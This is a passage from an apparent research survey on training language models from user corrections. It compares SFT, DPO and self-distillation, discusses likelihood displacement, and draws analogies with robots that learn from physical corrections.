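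Later studies cover far more messages but use broader categories. *WildReward* (2026) and *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) both used language models to classify messages in WildChat, a large collection of conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. *WildReward* counts about 17% of follow-up messages as negative feedback. Jin and colleagues classify 26.5% of all user messages as new attempts with feedback, which is 36% of the messages that follow an opening request. Their category is wider because it includes refined prompts and requests for more detail. Neither study separates feedback that states a replacement from other feedback.

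Automatic labels for finer categories may not be reliable. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. When they asked GPT-4o-mini to sort the messages into six types, including corrections with and without information about the fix, it chose the right type only 49% of the time. All these chat logs also date mostly from 2023, when assistants made different mistakes from today's.

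More recent data comes from coding agents, which write and change software for users. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share them. According to labels from a language model, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. *PersonaForge* (2026), which looks for particular words and phrases, finds that users signalled errors in 38.7% of sessions with more than one turn. The largest group of these corrections concerned context the assistant had lost.

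Such corrections are often very short. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) includes instructions for a simulated user to behave like people in real coding sessions and to make about 30% of its turns short corrections of mostly correct work, such as "put it in utils" or "don't touch the tests". Each example names a change or a limit and leaves the rest to the agent. If real corrections are like this, a learner's main difficulty is grounding.

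Edits by coding-agent users also rarely show what the agent should have written. In the sessions where agents wrote some of the final code, about 59% of the agents' code survived into what users saved to their projects. Agents overwrote about 8% of it, and users deleted about 30% and replaced less than 3% with their own code. A deletion is evidence that the user preferred the project without those lines, but it doesn't show what, if anything, the agent should have written there.

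Code doesn't always survive because users approved of it. When agents wrote nearly all the code in a project update, 65% of their output survived, compared with 56% when users also wrote some of the code. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher rate may be because the agents' code was better or because users checked it less carefully.

They also sorted the sessions by how the user behaved. In the most common type, the user was an "expert nitpicker", who repeatedly corrected details while keeping the same goal. Users changed their goals partway through in only 5% to 8% of sessions. This somewhat supports coactive learning's assumption that a series of corrections reflects one stable standard. But these developers were early adopters who had chosen to record their sessions, so other users may behave differently.

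To tell the readings apart, researchers need to know what users thought of X as well as what they typed. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) records why a user was privately dissatisfied with an answer, along with their next message. If users often notice three faults and mention only the worst one, that would support the nearest-fix reading. If their messages cover everything they disliked, a learner could more safely treat the rest of the answer as approved.

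### What this implies for a stated replacement

A person who says "you should have said X" has already seen the draft, Y, just as the translators and grammar correctors had. Y may therefore influence X in the same way, by suggesting a structure or wording that the person would not otherwise have used.

The effort involved is different, though. A translator who changes one word of a 60-word draft keeps the other 59 for free. A chat user who states the whole email has to type all 60 words. For stated replacements, the effort model should therefore charge for the length of X instead of its distance from Y:

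$$P(X \mid r) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, r(X) - \lambda\, \text{length}(X)\big)$$

This version predicts that users will give short replacements or name only the part that was wrong, as in the coding examples. It also makes the words shared by X and Y better evidence of what the user wants. Someone editing a draft might leave a phrase alone to save effort, but someone who has to retype the phrase doesn't have that reason to keep it (unless they copy and paste it).

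Translators and crowd workers had to consider every sentence, and most of them were told to change as little as possible. Chat users choose whether to respond, and nobody asks them to preserve the assistant's wording. Their corrections may therefore differ more from Y than the translation and grammar studies suggest, and their silence is weaker evidence of approval.

Users may also have a different purpose from translators, who need a usable text now. Someone who says "you should have said X" may be trying to teach the assistant for next time, or may only be complaining. A user who is teaching has reason to state X carefully, because the correction could affect many later answers. Jin and colleagues expect people to give more feedback once they know that models learn from it, but they don't test whether that feedback would also be closer to what people ideally want.

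## Which reading trains better language models?

SFT follows from the optimal reading and DPO from the improvement reading. A method can train a good assistant even if its account of how people make corrections is wrong, so choosing between the two also requires a direct test. Misra and colleagues trained the same model on the same edits with each method, then measured how much editing the new drafts needed. They did not test the method that learns from edit distance.

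### Users with written preferences

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues built the tasks for *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*. An assistant summarises documents or writes emails from notes for a simulated user, who has a hidden list of preferences for each type of document. For example, the user may want Wikipedia articles summarised in bullet points and film reviews summarised as questions and answers.

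Gao and colleagues used GPT-4 as the assistant and didn't train it. After each edit, the assistant wrote and stored a short description of a preference that would explain the change. For a new document, the best versions found the five most similar earlier documents, merged their descriptions and added the result to the prompt. Over 200 documents, this reduced total edit distance by about 32% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with no learning. An assistant that knew the true preferences reduced it by 86% and 94%.

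Two weaker methods show why the grounding matters. One put five earlier drafts and their edits in the prompt instead of a description, so the assistant had to work out which property of each edit to copy. Total editing fell by 20% for summaries and hardly changed for emails. In the other, the assistant inferred a single description for all documents. Summaries then needed more editing than with no learning, because a preference that suits film reviews can spoil a summary of a news story.

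Misra and colleagues kept the tasks but chose an assistant they could train, Llama 3.1 8B. It has eight billion parameters and is far weaker than current assistants. Another model, Qwen3 32B, simulated the user. For each kind of user, they collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails.

### Users who fix everything and users who fix some faults

A *strong* user edits each draft to meet every preference on the list. A *weak* user picks a few preferences at random each time, perhaps "brief" and "second person narrative", and ignores the others. The ideal draft is the same for both, since a draft that meets every preference also meets whichever ones the weak user picks. But the weak user's X is usually further from that ideal.

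All the tests used the strong user, regardless of which user supplied the training data. Each test covered 200 drafts and ran three times with different random seeds. The scores below are edit distances divided by the number of words in the draft. A score of 0.5 means one edit for every two words, and lower is better.

| Training method | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
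|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.511 | 0.492 |
| SFT | 0.538 | 0.930 | 0.416 | 0.454 |
| DPO | 1.079 | 0.827 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| SFT and DPO losses added together | 0.209 | 0.359 | 0.344 | 0.486 |
| Choice among the three trained models | 0.277 | 0.440 | 0.420 | 0.374 |

DPO did better than SFT on emails from both strong and weak users, but SFT did much better on summaries from strong users. On summaries from weak users, DPO had the better average (0.827 ± 0.06, compared with 0.930 ± 0.19 for SFT, where lower is better), but the error ranges overlap.

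The change from strong to weak users is more informative than the overall ranking. In theory, SFT should do worse when users seldom write the optimal response, and DPO shouldn't. Training on weak instead of strong users raised SFT's score (lower is better) by 0.39 on summaries and 0.04 on emails. DPO's score fell by 0.25 on summaries and stayed the same on emails. Misra and colleagues then tested the same trained models with Llama 3.3 70B as the user, and SFT again worsened more than DPO on both tasks. This is fairly good evidence that SFT depends more on complete corrections.

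It's weaker evidence that a developer with incomplete corrections should prefer DPO. With the second simulated user, DPO still did better than SFT on emails, but the two methods were about equal on summaries from weak users (0.770 for SFT and 0.780 for DPO).

The theory also doesn't explain why DPO made summaries worse than no training when the data came from strong users. Part of the reason may be that the DPO models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. Misra and colleagues cut off every method's drafts where the text began to repeat 200 characters in a row. An edit distance can't exceed the length of the longer text, so an average above 1 means the user's text was sometimes longer than the draft. Drafts cut short because they began repeating early could have had this effect. In that case, the score partly measures repetition rather than a wrong idea of what the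 user wants.

How they chose the training settings may also have favoured SFT. For every method, they picked the settings that made a held-out set of 200 user edits most probable. SFT directly maximises the probability of user edits, whereas DPO can meet its own objective while making them less probable.

The simulated weak user ignores preferences at random, but a real person who stops early probably fixes the worst faults or the easiest ones, so the comparison includes no user who behaves as the nearest-fix reading describes. Neither simulated user has a reason to put a fault back into a good draft, so the balance equation behind DPO's guarantee probably fails for both.

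Language models may also edit too readily. When Gao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to edit drafts, it changed every one, even those that already met the preferences. They had to ask it first whether a draft was acceptable, and request an edit only if it wasn't. Three people who edited drafts to fit given preferences left 60% of the trained-by-description drafts unchanged, and 77% of the drafts written with the true preferences. Misra and colleagues leave a study with human users for future work.

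### Combining SFT and DPO

The simplest combination adds the two losses:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{SFT}}$$

Here λ is the weight of the SFT term (not the effort penalty), and Misra and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 1. On summaries from strong users, the combined loss scored 0.209, far better than either method alone. A compromise between two readings would more likely score between the two methods, so the SFT term probably corrected a problem in DPO. However, these models still had the repetition problem.

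The combination was less reliable on emails. With data from strong users it matched DPO, but with data from weak users it scored 0.486, hardly better than no training. Misra and colleagues suggest that they may have chosen λ badly. The SFT term may also have trained the model to copy the faults that weak users left uncorrected.

Their other combination keeps the SFT model, the DPO model and the combined-loss model, and picks one of them for each draft. In round t it uses the model π with the lowest value of

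$$\frac{C(\pi)}{N(\pi)} - b\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(\pi)}}$$

where N(π) is the number of drafts the model has written so far and C(π) is the total editing they needed. The first term is the model's average cost. The second is a bonus for models with few drafts, so that one unlucky draft doesn't rule a model out for good, and b sets its size.

This resembles keeping a belief over readings, but it scores each reading by how much editing its drafts need, not by how well the reading predicts corrections. It can therefore adapt to users whose habits differ from those in the training data. However, exploration can worsen results. On emails from strong users, the rule scored 0.420, slightly worse than any of the three models alone, though the error range was wide. Misra and colleagues emphasise that the rule had the smallest worst-case gap from the best method, but its gap of 0.159 was practically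 the same as the combined loss's 0.161.

### How DPO can make X less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of X and Y, measured against the reference policy. If training lowers the log-probability of X by 4 and that of Y by 10, the gap grows by 6 and the loss falls, but X becomes about 55 times less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*. Because the probabilities of all texts add up to one, the probability that X and Y lose must go to other texts.

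Take again the assistant that writes emails of 10, 7, 4 or 1 sentences, and suppose that training can change only one number, w, its general taste for brevity. The probability of each length is proportional to exp(wk), where k is the number of steps below 10 sentences. At w = 0, each length has a probability of 25%. The user cuts 10 sentences to 7, and DPO raises w, because that makes 7 more probable relative to 10. These are the probabilities once w reaches 1:

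| Length | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 10 sentences (Y) | 25% | 3% |
| 7 sentences (X) | 25% | 9% |
| 4 sentences | 25% | 24% |
| 1 sentence | 25% | 64% |

DPO has moved probability past X, in the direction of the edit. This is an improvement if the user wanted one sentence but stopped editing early, and a mistake if 7 was the ideal. Since a pair can't show how far X is from the ideal, the result depends on how the model happens to generalise.

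The cause is that texts share parameters. Let $g_X$ be the gradient of $\log \pi(X)$, which is the direction of change in the parameters that raises X's probability fastest, and define $g_Y$ in the same way. A DPO step on one pair moves the parameters along $g_X - g_Y$. For a small step, this gives

$$\text{change in } \log \pi(X) \ \propto\ \|g_X\|^2 - g_X \cdot g_Y$$

The first term is the effect of pushing X up, and the second is the effect on X of pushing Y down. X becomes less probable if the second is larger. In the example, $g_X$ is −0.5 and $g_Y$ is −1.5 at the start, so the change is proportional to 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. If the model had a separate score for each email, the expression would equal one plus Y's probability minus X's probability, which is never negative, so a small step couldn't lower X's probability.

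Similar texts tend to have similar gradients, which is a reason to expect this problem with corrections. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) calculated the product $g_X \cdot g_Y$ for a test set of answer pairs and found it positive for 71% of them. In those pairs, lowering Y's probability also pushes X's down, though not always by enough to outweigh the upward push from X's own term. To reduce the effect, they multiply Y's term in the DPO loss by a number slightly below 1. X then keeps more of its probability, but the model separates X from Y less well, so they recommend only a small reduction.

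In the worst cases, the probability goes to answers that contradict X. Razin and colleagues trained small models on a single prompt that asked whether they agreed with a statement. When they trained a one-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, and "Yes" became much more probable. They attribute this to the model representing "No" and "Never" by similar vectors. Subtracting one from the other cancels much of their shared negative meaning, and what remains can point towards unrelated or opposite words.

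### Which corrections are at risk

A developer would like to know in advance which pairs cause displacement. Pal and others proposed in 2024 that displacement happens when the edit distance between the two texts in a pair is small relative to their length. If so, most corrections risk causing it, since people usually keep most of the draft.

Razin and colleagues instead compare the model's internal representations. As a language model processes a text, it computes a *hidden embedding* at each position, a vector from which it predicts the next word. Let $H_X$ be the sum of these vectors over X, and $H_Y$ the sum over Y. The *centered hidden embedding similarity* is

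$$\text{CHES} = H_X \cdot H_Y - \|H_X\|^2$$

This is the gradient condition with its sign reversed and hidden embeddings in place of gradients. A high score predicts that X will lose probability. The score depends on both the model and the texts, so a correction that is safe for one model may harm another.

The researchers compared the two explanations by ranking the pairs in public preference datasets by each measure, taking groups of 512 pairs from five points in each ranking, and training three models separately on each group. On the main dataset, training on groups with higher CHES scores always reduced the probability of X more. Edit distance didn't predict the reductions, and X became more probable after training on almost all the groups chosen by edit distance. For these datasets, the evidence clearly favours the hidden-embedding explanation.

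It's less clear that the result holds for corrections. In the main dataset, different models wrote the two answers independently, so probably few pairs match in 59 words out of 60. Razin and colleagues also found that in pairs with high CHES scores, the rejected answer is often longer than the preferred one, as it is when a user cuts three paragraphs to two sentences.

Displacement can make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, but one was better. Training reduced the refusal rate from 74% to 33%. Adding an SFT term to the loss prevented this drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusals further.

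Such strict filtering works badly for corrections, because a small fix to a good draft is often the most precise evidence a user gives. If the user changes only "3 pm" to "4 pm", there is little doubt about what was wrong. A filter that removes near-identical pairs would discard this correction and keep the vaguer ones.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, raise the same objection to filtering. They use ordinary training for pairs to which the reference model gives clearly different probabilities. For the rest, they make small random changes to the model's parameters, check which changes raise X's probability and lower Y's, and combine the successful ones into an update. Unlike a DPO step, this searches directly for changes that make X more likely. They report better benchmark results than existing methods on several families of models,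 but say only that their measurements on individual pairs are consistent with less displacement. They cite both Pal's and Razin's explanations without choosing between them.

Adding an SFT term is simpler, and developers still do it. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses DPO to train agents on pairs of an original run and an edited version with the same final answer, and adds an SFT-style term for the edited run. Training on one set of pairs still diverged when it started from a model fine-tuned on the original runs. Accuracy held up better when each model was first fine-tuned on its own kind of edited run. The edits restructure an agent's work and don't come from users, but the result suggests applying SFT to X before training on the contrast with Y.

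### Letting the model interpret the reply

SFT and DPO both need a complete X, but chat users rarely write one. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid this problem by having the model work out what the user's reply implies about its answer. The model scores its answer Y twice, once as it originally saw the prompt and once with the user's reply added as a "future user message" to guide the answer. For the word in position i, the training signal is

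$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(Y_i \mid \text{prompt}, \text{reply}, Y_{<i})}{\pi(Y_i \mid \text{prompt}, Y_{<i})}$$

where $Y_{<i}$ is the part of Y before that word. Training raises the probability of words with a positive $A_i$ and lowers that of words with a negative one. This is *self-distillation*, because the model learns to imitate the version of itself that has seen the reply.

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only". Suppose the model originally gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 60%, but gives it 3% after seeing the complaint. Then $A_i$ is log(0.03/0.6), or about −3, and training makes the comma less likely. If the probability of "YES" itself rises from 50% to 60%, its $A_i$ is about 0.18. The user didn't specify which words were wrong, but these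 changes in the model's probabilities can identify them.

"You should have said Tuesday" would work in the same way. After the reply, the word "Thursday" in the draft becomes much less probable, while a room number later in the sentence stays about as probable as before. Nobody has to write out the full corrected sentence, and the method doesn't treat the other words as approved just because the user didn't mention them. A fuller version compares the model's probabilities for every possible next word at each position, so it can also raise the probability of "Tuesday" directly.

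The method therefore trains the model toward the distribution of answers it would give after seeing the reply. Which of the three readings applies depends on the model's existing tendencies, which determine whether "Tuesday" is treated as a correction to this one word, a correction for this kind of meeting or a general rule. If the model misinterprets the reply, training reinforces the mistake. The signal resembles the reward in Stephan and colleagues' method, which also compares a model's probabilities with and without a user's comment.

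Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a reward interpretation that rests on two main assumptions. The user chooses a reply by a Boltzmann rule:

$$p(\text{reply} \mid \text{prompt}, Y) \propto p(\text{reply} \mid \text{prompt})\, \exp\big(r(Y, \text{reply})\big)$$

And the model that has seen the reply behaves like a Bayesian who is guessing which answer came before it:

$$\pi(Y \mid \text{prompt}, \text{reply}) \propto \pi(Y \mid \text{prompt})\; p(\text{reply} \mid \text{prompt}, Y)$$

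If the reward $r(Y)$ is an average over the user's possible replies, the average log ratio for a whole answer equals $r(Y) - \log Z(Y)$, where $Z(Y)$ comes from normalising the first formula. Because $Z(Y)$ varies with $Y$, the method doesn't maximise reward alone, even under these assumptions.

The second assumption also gives the wrong sign in the example about water. Suppose the model writes "YES" and "YES, water is wet" equally often, and the user complains about extra words 10% of the time after the short answer and 90% of the time after the long one. After a complaint, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the long answer from 50% to 90%. Training on the ratio of these probabilities would reinforce the answer the user rejected. The method works because the prompt presents the reply as guidance, so the model treats the complaint as an instruction instead of evidence about which answer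 it gave. Kleine Buening and colleagues call their assumptions idealised, and the case for the method has to rest on its results.

They trained several models on about 14,000 real conversations with older OpenAI models, from a collection that others had filtered for signs of feedback. The results for two of the models were as follows:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B, before | Qwen3-4B, after | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, after |
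|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general answers) | 37.9 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts (maths and code) | 9.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 8.0 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 16.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 63.3 |

The larger model improved on everything, while the smaller one gained most on general answers but got worse at maths and code. Kleine Buening and colleagues infer that the method works best when the model can reliably interpret replies, which makes sense because replies are the method's only feedback. When the larger model was trained on conversations picked at random from the unfiltered collection, its AlpacaEval score rose only to 50.7 and its score on hard prompts fell slightly.

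When a user's follow-up has nothing to do with the model's answer, the training signal is close to zero. If the user asks for an email and then for 27 times 4, the second request causes almost no change, but a request to make the email more formal strongly penalises words such as "Hey" and "Quick". In a simulation where the user preferred short, casual answers for beginners, a judge model preferred the trained model to the original over 85% of the time after 50 exchanges. When the user's preference reversed after 250 exchanges, the trained model soon adapted. A single model both played the user and judged the answers, so these win rates may be higher than real users would report.

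Kleine Buening and colleagues also report that SFT on the same conversations halved the smaller model's AlpacaEval score, from 37.9 to 18.9. The training targets were the assistants' original answers, including those that users had complained about, so this result isn't evidence against the optimal reading. A fair test would compare SFT on corrected answers with DPO on pairs of corrected and original answers.

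Other evidence on learning from the content of replies is mixed. Liu and colleagues compared training that used the content of users' replies with training that used only whether those replies were positive or negative. Using the content helped on a benchmark of short questions written by people, but not on one with longer and more complex questions.

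## When does a correction mislead about what the corrector wants?

SFT and DPO use every difference between X and Y, whether or not the user cared about it. If a user cuts a 12-sentence email in half and the deleted half happens to contain the only apology, a model trained on X may learn to leave out apologies as well as to write shorter emails.

### Changes the corrector didn't intend

The same thing happens with robot arms. Someone who pushes an arm down to bring a cup closer to the table may also tilt the cup. The update that Losey and colleagues derived for pushes, which is also the preference perceptron's, would change the robot's weights for both height and tilt. They therefore tested a second rule that assumes each push was about a single feature, and picks the one that changed most:

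$$i^* = \arg\max_i \big|\Phi_i(\xi_H) - \Phi_i(\xi_R)\big|$$

The robot then updates only the weight of feature $i^*$. It can select a different feature at the next moment, so a person can still teach it several things in turn.

Picking the feature that changed most is a shortcut. For each weight, the full derivation predicts how all the features would change if the robot altered only that weight and planned a new path. It then picks the weight whose predicted changes best match the observed ones. The two methods can disagree when features tend to change together. Suppose making an email one unit shorter usually makes it 1.2 units blunter, while making it blunter has no effect on length. A user's edit makes an email 0.3 units shorter and 0.4 units blunter. The shortcut picks bluntness because it changed most. The full rule picks brevity, which scores 0.3 + 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.78, over bluntness,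 which scores 0.4. Losey and colleagues used the shortcut because the full calculation is hard to do in real time.

They compared the two updates in a simulation where a person wanted a cup carried closer to the table but also tended to pull it towards their own body. The person had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated one at a time. When the simulated person made no accidental changes, the two robots behaved identically.

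Twelve people then corrected a real arm under both rules. In one task only the height of the cup was wrong, and in the other both its height and its tilt were wrong. The table shows how updating one weight at a time compared with updating all of them:

| Measure | Only height wrong | Height and tilt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between learned and true weights | no significant difference | better |
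| Height of the cup on the learned path | worse | better |
| Tilt of the cup on the learned path | better | better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | fewer | fewer |

The result for height was probably worse because a push meant to lower the cup can change its tilt more than its height. The robot then changes the weight for tilt and learns nothing about height. People thought the one-at-a-time robot needed less undoing, but they didn't spend less time or force correcting it. They also knew which rule the robot was using, so some may have adapted their pushes to it.

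The rule needs care with text, because which feature "changed most" depends on how the developer scales the features. Suppose the halved email also became less formal by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the scale for length runs from 0 to 20 sentences, losing six sentences is a change of 0.3, so the learner updates brevity. If it runs from 0 to 60, the change is 0.1, so the learner updates formality. An edit can also have two purposes, and a log of edits may contain only one chance to learn the second, whereas a robot gets many readings from one long push.

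### Reasons the learner can't represent

A correction can mislead when the learner has no feature that captures its purpose. Suppose a user changes "Hi guys" to "Dear all" because the first greeting leaves out some of the recipients. A learner whose only features are length and formality will infer that the user likes formality. More data may not help, because Bayes' rule divides probability among the hypotheses the learner has, even if all of them are wrong.

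Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, estimate whether *any* of the learner's hypotheses explains what a person did. They do this by inferring the rationality parameter β along with the reward weights. If some reward in the learner's repertoire explains the behaviour, the person will look fairly rational under that reward. If none does, the person will look random under all of them, and the learner should infer a low β. (They fix the length of the weight vector, since otherwise larger weights could make up for a smaller β.)

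Suppose a learner can represent only a taste for short emails or a taste for long ones, with the preferred length worth one point more than the other. If a user shortens nine drafts out of ten, the best fit is a taste for short emails with a β of about 2.2. If the user shortens five and lengthens five, the best-fitting β is zero for either taste. But the user may have been adding missing deadlines and cutting repeated ones, a preference the learner can't represent.

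A robot can't do the full calculation fast enough during a push, so Bobu and colleagues use an estimate based on wasted effort. Let $u$ be the person's push and $u^*$ the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Then

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2)}$$

where k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is the weight on effort. Take k = 2, λ = 1 and a smallest push with a squared size of 1. If the person's push has a squared size of 1.2, the estimate is 5. If the person pushes mostly sideways, with a squared size of 5, it falls to 0.25. Such a push is a very inefficient way to lower the cup, so the person probably wanted something else.

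The robot converts this estimate into a probability p that its features can explain the push, using data from pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. It then multiplies the ordinary update by p:

$$\hat\theta \leftarrow \hat\theta + \alpha\, p\,[\,\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\,]$$

With p at 1 this is the all-at-once update, and with p at 0 the robot ignores the push.

In one study, 12 people corrected robots, sometimes about a feature the robot knew and sometimes about one it didn't. When the feature was unknown, the robot that used p ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that trusted every push. When the feature was known, the two did about equally well. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the robot that used p. However, they saw no significant difference in how well the robots completed the task or understood what they wanted, which makes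 sense because a robot that ignores a correction avoids learning the wrong thing but still doesn't learn what the person meant.

The method can also assign high confidence to a wrong explanation. Bobu and colleagues asked people to guide the robot's arm while keeping a cup away from their bodies, a feature the robot lacked. From one starting position, the robot correctly inferred that it couldn't explain the movements. From another, some of the movements also kept the cup away from a laptop, which the robot had a feature for, and it inferred with high confidence that these people were protecting the laptop. "Dear all" is the same kind of case, since formality explains it well.

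The opposite error occurs when the learner has the right feature but defines it badly. The robot measured closeness to the table by adding up the distance at every point of the path, so by its measure the ideal movement was to drop to the table at once and stay there. People lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration looked noisy, but twelve together were enough for the robot to identify the feature.

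Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a low β doesn't show whether the learner lacks a feature or has the wrong model of how people choose. They also expect detection to get harder as the learner's set of hypotheses grows, because some hypothesis will fit almost any single correction. This limitation is serious for language models, which can represent a huge range of tastes. A developer would need varied corrections from the same user, so that a wrong explanation that fits one correction fails on another.

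### Asking for the reason

When the learner can't explain a correction, it can ask the user for a reason. *Coactive Critiquing* (Teso, Dragone and Passerini, 2017) adds this step to coactive learning. In its example, a user would rather visit a museum than a park on a trip to New York, and explains that they prefer indoor activities in winter. The learner adds that reason as a new feature, which it can apply to other trips.

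The algorithm starts with a few features and collects corrections as before. After each one, it checks whether any set of weights ranks every X above its Y. If none does, it asks why the latest X is better, adds the answer as a feature with a weight of zero, and updates as usual.

Suppose the only feature is brevity (+1 for short, −1 for long), and a user shortens an email to a colleague but lengthens one to a client. The first correction requires a positive weight on brevity and the second a negative one, so the learner prompts the user for a reason. The user answers that clients need the background. The learner then adds a feature that is 1 for a long email to a client and 0 otherwise. Weights of 1 on brevity and 3 on the new feature fit both corrections.

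Missing features also weaken the guarantee. Let $\eta_t$ be the part of the improvement in round t that comes from features the learner doesn't have yet. Teso and colleagues prove that coactive learning's bound on average regret still holds with $\xi_t + \eta_t$ in place of the slack $\xi_t$. If a missing feature accounts for 0.1 of the improvement in every round and α is 0.5, it adds 0.2 to the bound no matter how long learning continues. The most useful answer is the feature that contributed most to the improvement, since adding it removes the largest part of η.

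They tested the method on simulated users who made the smallest change that improved the output, much as the nearest-fix reading assumes. In an artificial task with 50 features, the learner started with two and reached zero median regret after 41 rounds, when it had about 30. Ordinary coactive learning took 11 rounds when it had all 50 features from the start, but never reached zero with a fixed 80% of them. In a trip-planning task, the method eventually matched an ordinary coactive learner that had 60% of the features, or about 75, although it had acquired only about 20 itself.

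The simulated users always gave a reason, and it was always a feature of their true reward. Real people may not know why they prefer X, or may give a reason that sounds good. The test for when to ask also assumes that users are consistent. After one careless correction, there may be no weights that fit the whole log, and the learner would then ask for a reason every time. Teso and colleagues didn't see this in their experiments, though their simulated users did make some errors.

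### Judging by what happened later

"You should have said X" often comes after the user has acted on the answer. By then the user knows things that neither they nor the assistant knew when the assistant answered.

Suppose a user asks how to get to the airport. The train takes 45 minutes. Driving takes 30 minutes on 95% of days and two hours on the other 5%, when there is an accident. The average drive is 34.5 minutes, so the assistant recommends driving. There is an accident, and the user says, "You should have told me to take the train." The train would have been better that day, but driving was still the better recommendation if the user cares only about average travel time.

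The two judgements use different groundings. Let s be a way the day could turn out, and s* the way it did. A user who judges by what was knowable gives X the reward

$$\sum_s P(s \mid \text{what was known})\; r(X, s)$$

while a user who judges by the result gives it $r(X, s^*)$. Both fit the formalism of Jeon and colleagues, who allow an option to stand for a distribution of outcomes as well as for a single one.

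What the learner can conclude depends on whether the correction is based on what was knowable or on the result. Suppose the learner thinks the user is equally likely to care only about average time or to dread missing a flight so much that the train was the better advice from the start. With β at 2 and a one-point difference either way, a correction based on what was knowable raises the probability of dread to 88%. A correction based on the result may leave it at 50%, since either user would wish they had taken the train. The learner could find out more on a day without an accident. If the user still says that the assistant should have recommended the train, hindsight can't be the reason.

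A log of corrections makes this problem worse, because people complain mainly when things go wrong. If the assistant recommends driving for 100 trips, the user might accept the advice without comment 95 times and ask for the train five times. DPO on the five corrections would teach the assistant to recommend the train, which takes 10.5 minutes longer on average. The developer needs records of the other 95 trips to see that the advice usually worked.

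SFT has a further problem if X contains a fact that nobody knew at the time. A model trained to answer "There's been an accident, so take the train" learns to announce accidents without evidence. Rewriting X to use only what the assistant could have known would be safer, for example "Driving is usually faster, but take the train if you can't risk a long delay."

But waiting for results has advantages too. Suppose the assistant says, without having checked, that a shop has a certain printer cartridge in stock. The user is pleased with the answer until they get to the shop and find none. "You should have said you weren't sure" is then a fair correction, even judged only by what the assistant could have known at the time, and the user couldn't have made it earlier. A developer who collects feedback only straight after each answer would have recorded approval. The best log would contain both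 the result and the information the assistant had when it answered, but developers can't always reconstruct that information.

### Corrections meant as lessons

A corrector may also choose X because it teaches the assistant something, even if another output would have been just as good or better. Following Milli and Dragan's *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, we can call a corrector *literal* if they pick X for its reward, and *pedagogic* if they pick it for what a learner will conclude. In its simplest form, a pedagogic corrector with reward r chooses

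$$X = \arg\max_{X'} P_{\text{literal}}(r \mid X')$$

where $P_{\text{literal}}$ is the belief of a learner that expects literal corrections.

Suppose again that a user may like brevity, formality or both, and chooses without noise among four emails (short formal, short casual, long formal and long casual). A literal user who likes only brevity is equally happy with either short email and picks one at random. A pedagogic user with the same taste picks the short casual one, because it shows that formality doesn't matter. By the same reasoning, a pedagogic user who likes only formality picks the long formal email, and one who likes both picks the short formal email.

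A learner that expects teaching can therefore identify a pedagogic user's taste from a single correction. But if the user is literal and likes only brevity, half of their corrections will be short formal emails, and from each of these the learner will wrongly conclude that the user likes both brevity and formality. If the three tastes are equally common among literal users, the learner rules out the user's true taste a third of the time.

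The reverse mistake does less harm here. If the user is pedagogic and the learner treats corrections as literal, the learner still correctly identifies users who like only one quality. After the short formal email, it gives "both" a probability of only 50%, so it is less certain than it could be but hasn't ruled out the truth.

This asymmetry has a general explanation when the user and the learner want the same result. A learner designed for literal users does at least as well with them as one that expects teaching. A teacher who knows how the first learner interprets corrections can do at least as well as a literal user, because the teacher could always give the literal correction. So a learner that wrongly expects literal corrections does at least as well as one that wrongly expects lessons.

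Real teachers may not know how the learner interprets them, and this can reverse the result. A user who is tired of long emails might say "you should have just said 'Moved to Thursday'" to make a point, even though they would have wanted a greeting and a reason. An assistant that takes this literally will start writing three-word emails. A teacher may also correct only the greeting and leave a clumsy paragraph alone to keep the lesson clear, and the assistant may conclude that the paragraph was fine.

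Users have less room to exaggerate when they actually use X. An edited email that they send, for example, has to work as an email. If they only state a replacement and it seems extreme, the assistant could offer a more moderate version and see whether they accept it.

### Corrections that are wrong, or right for one person

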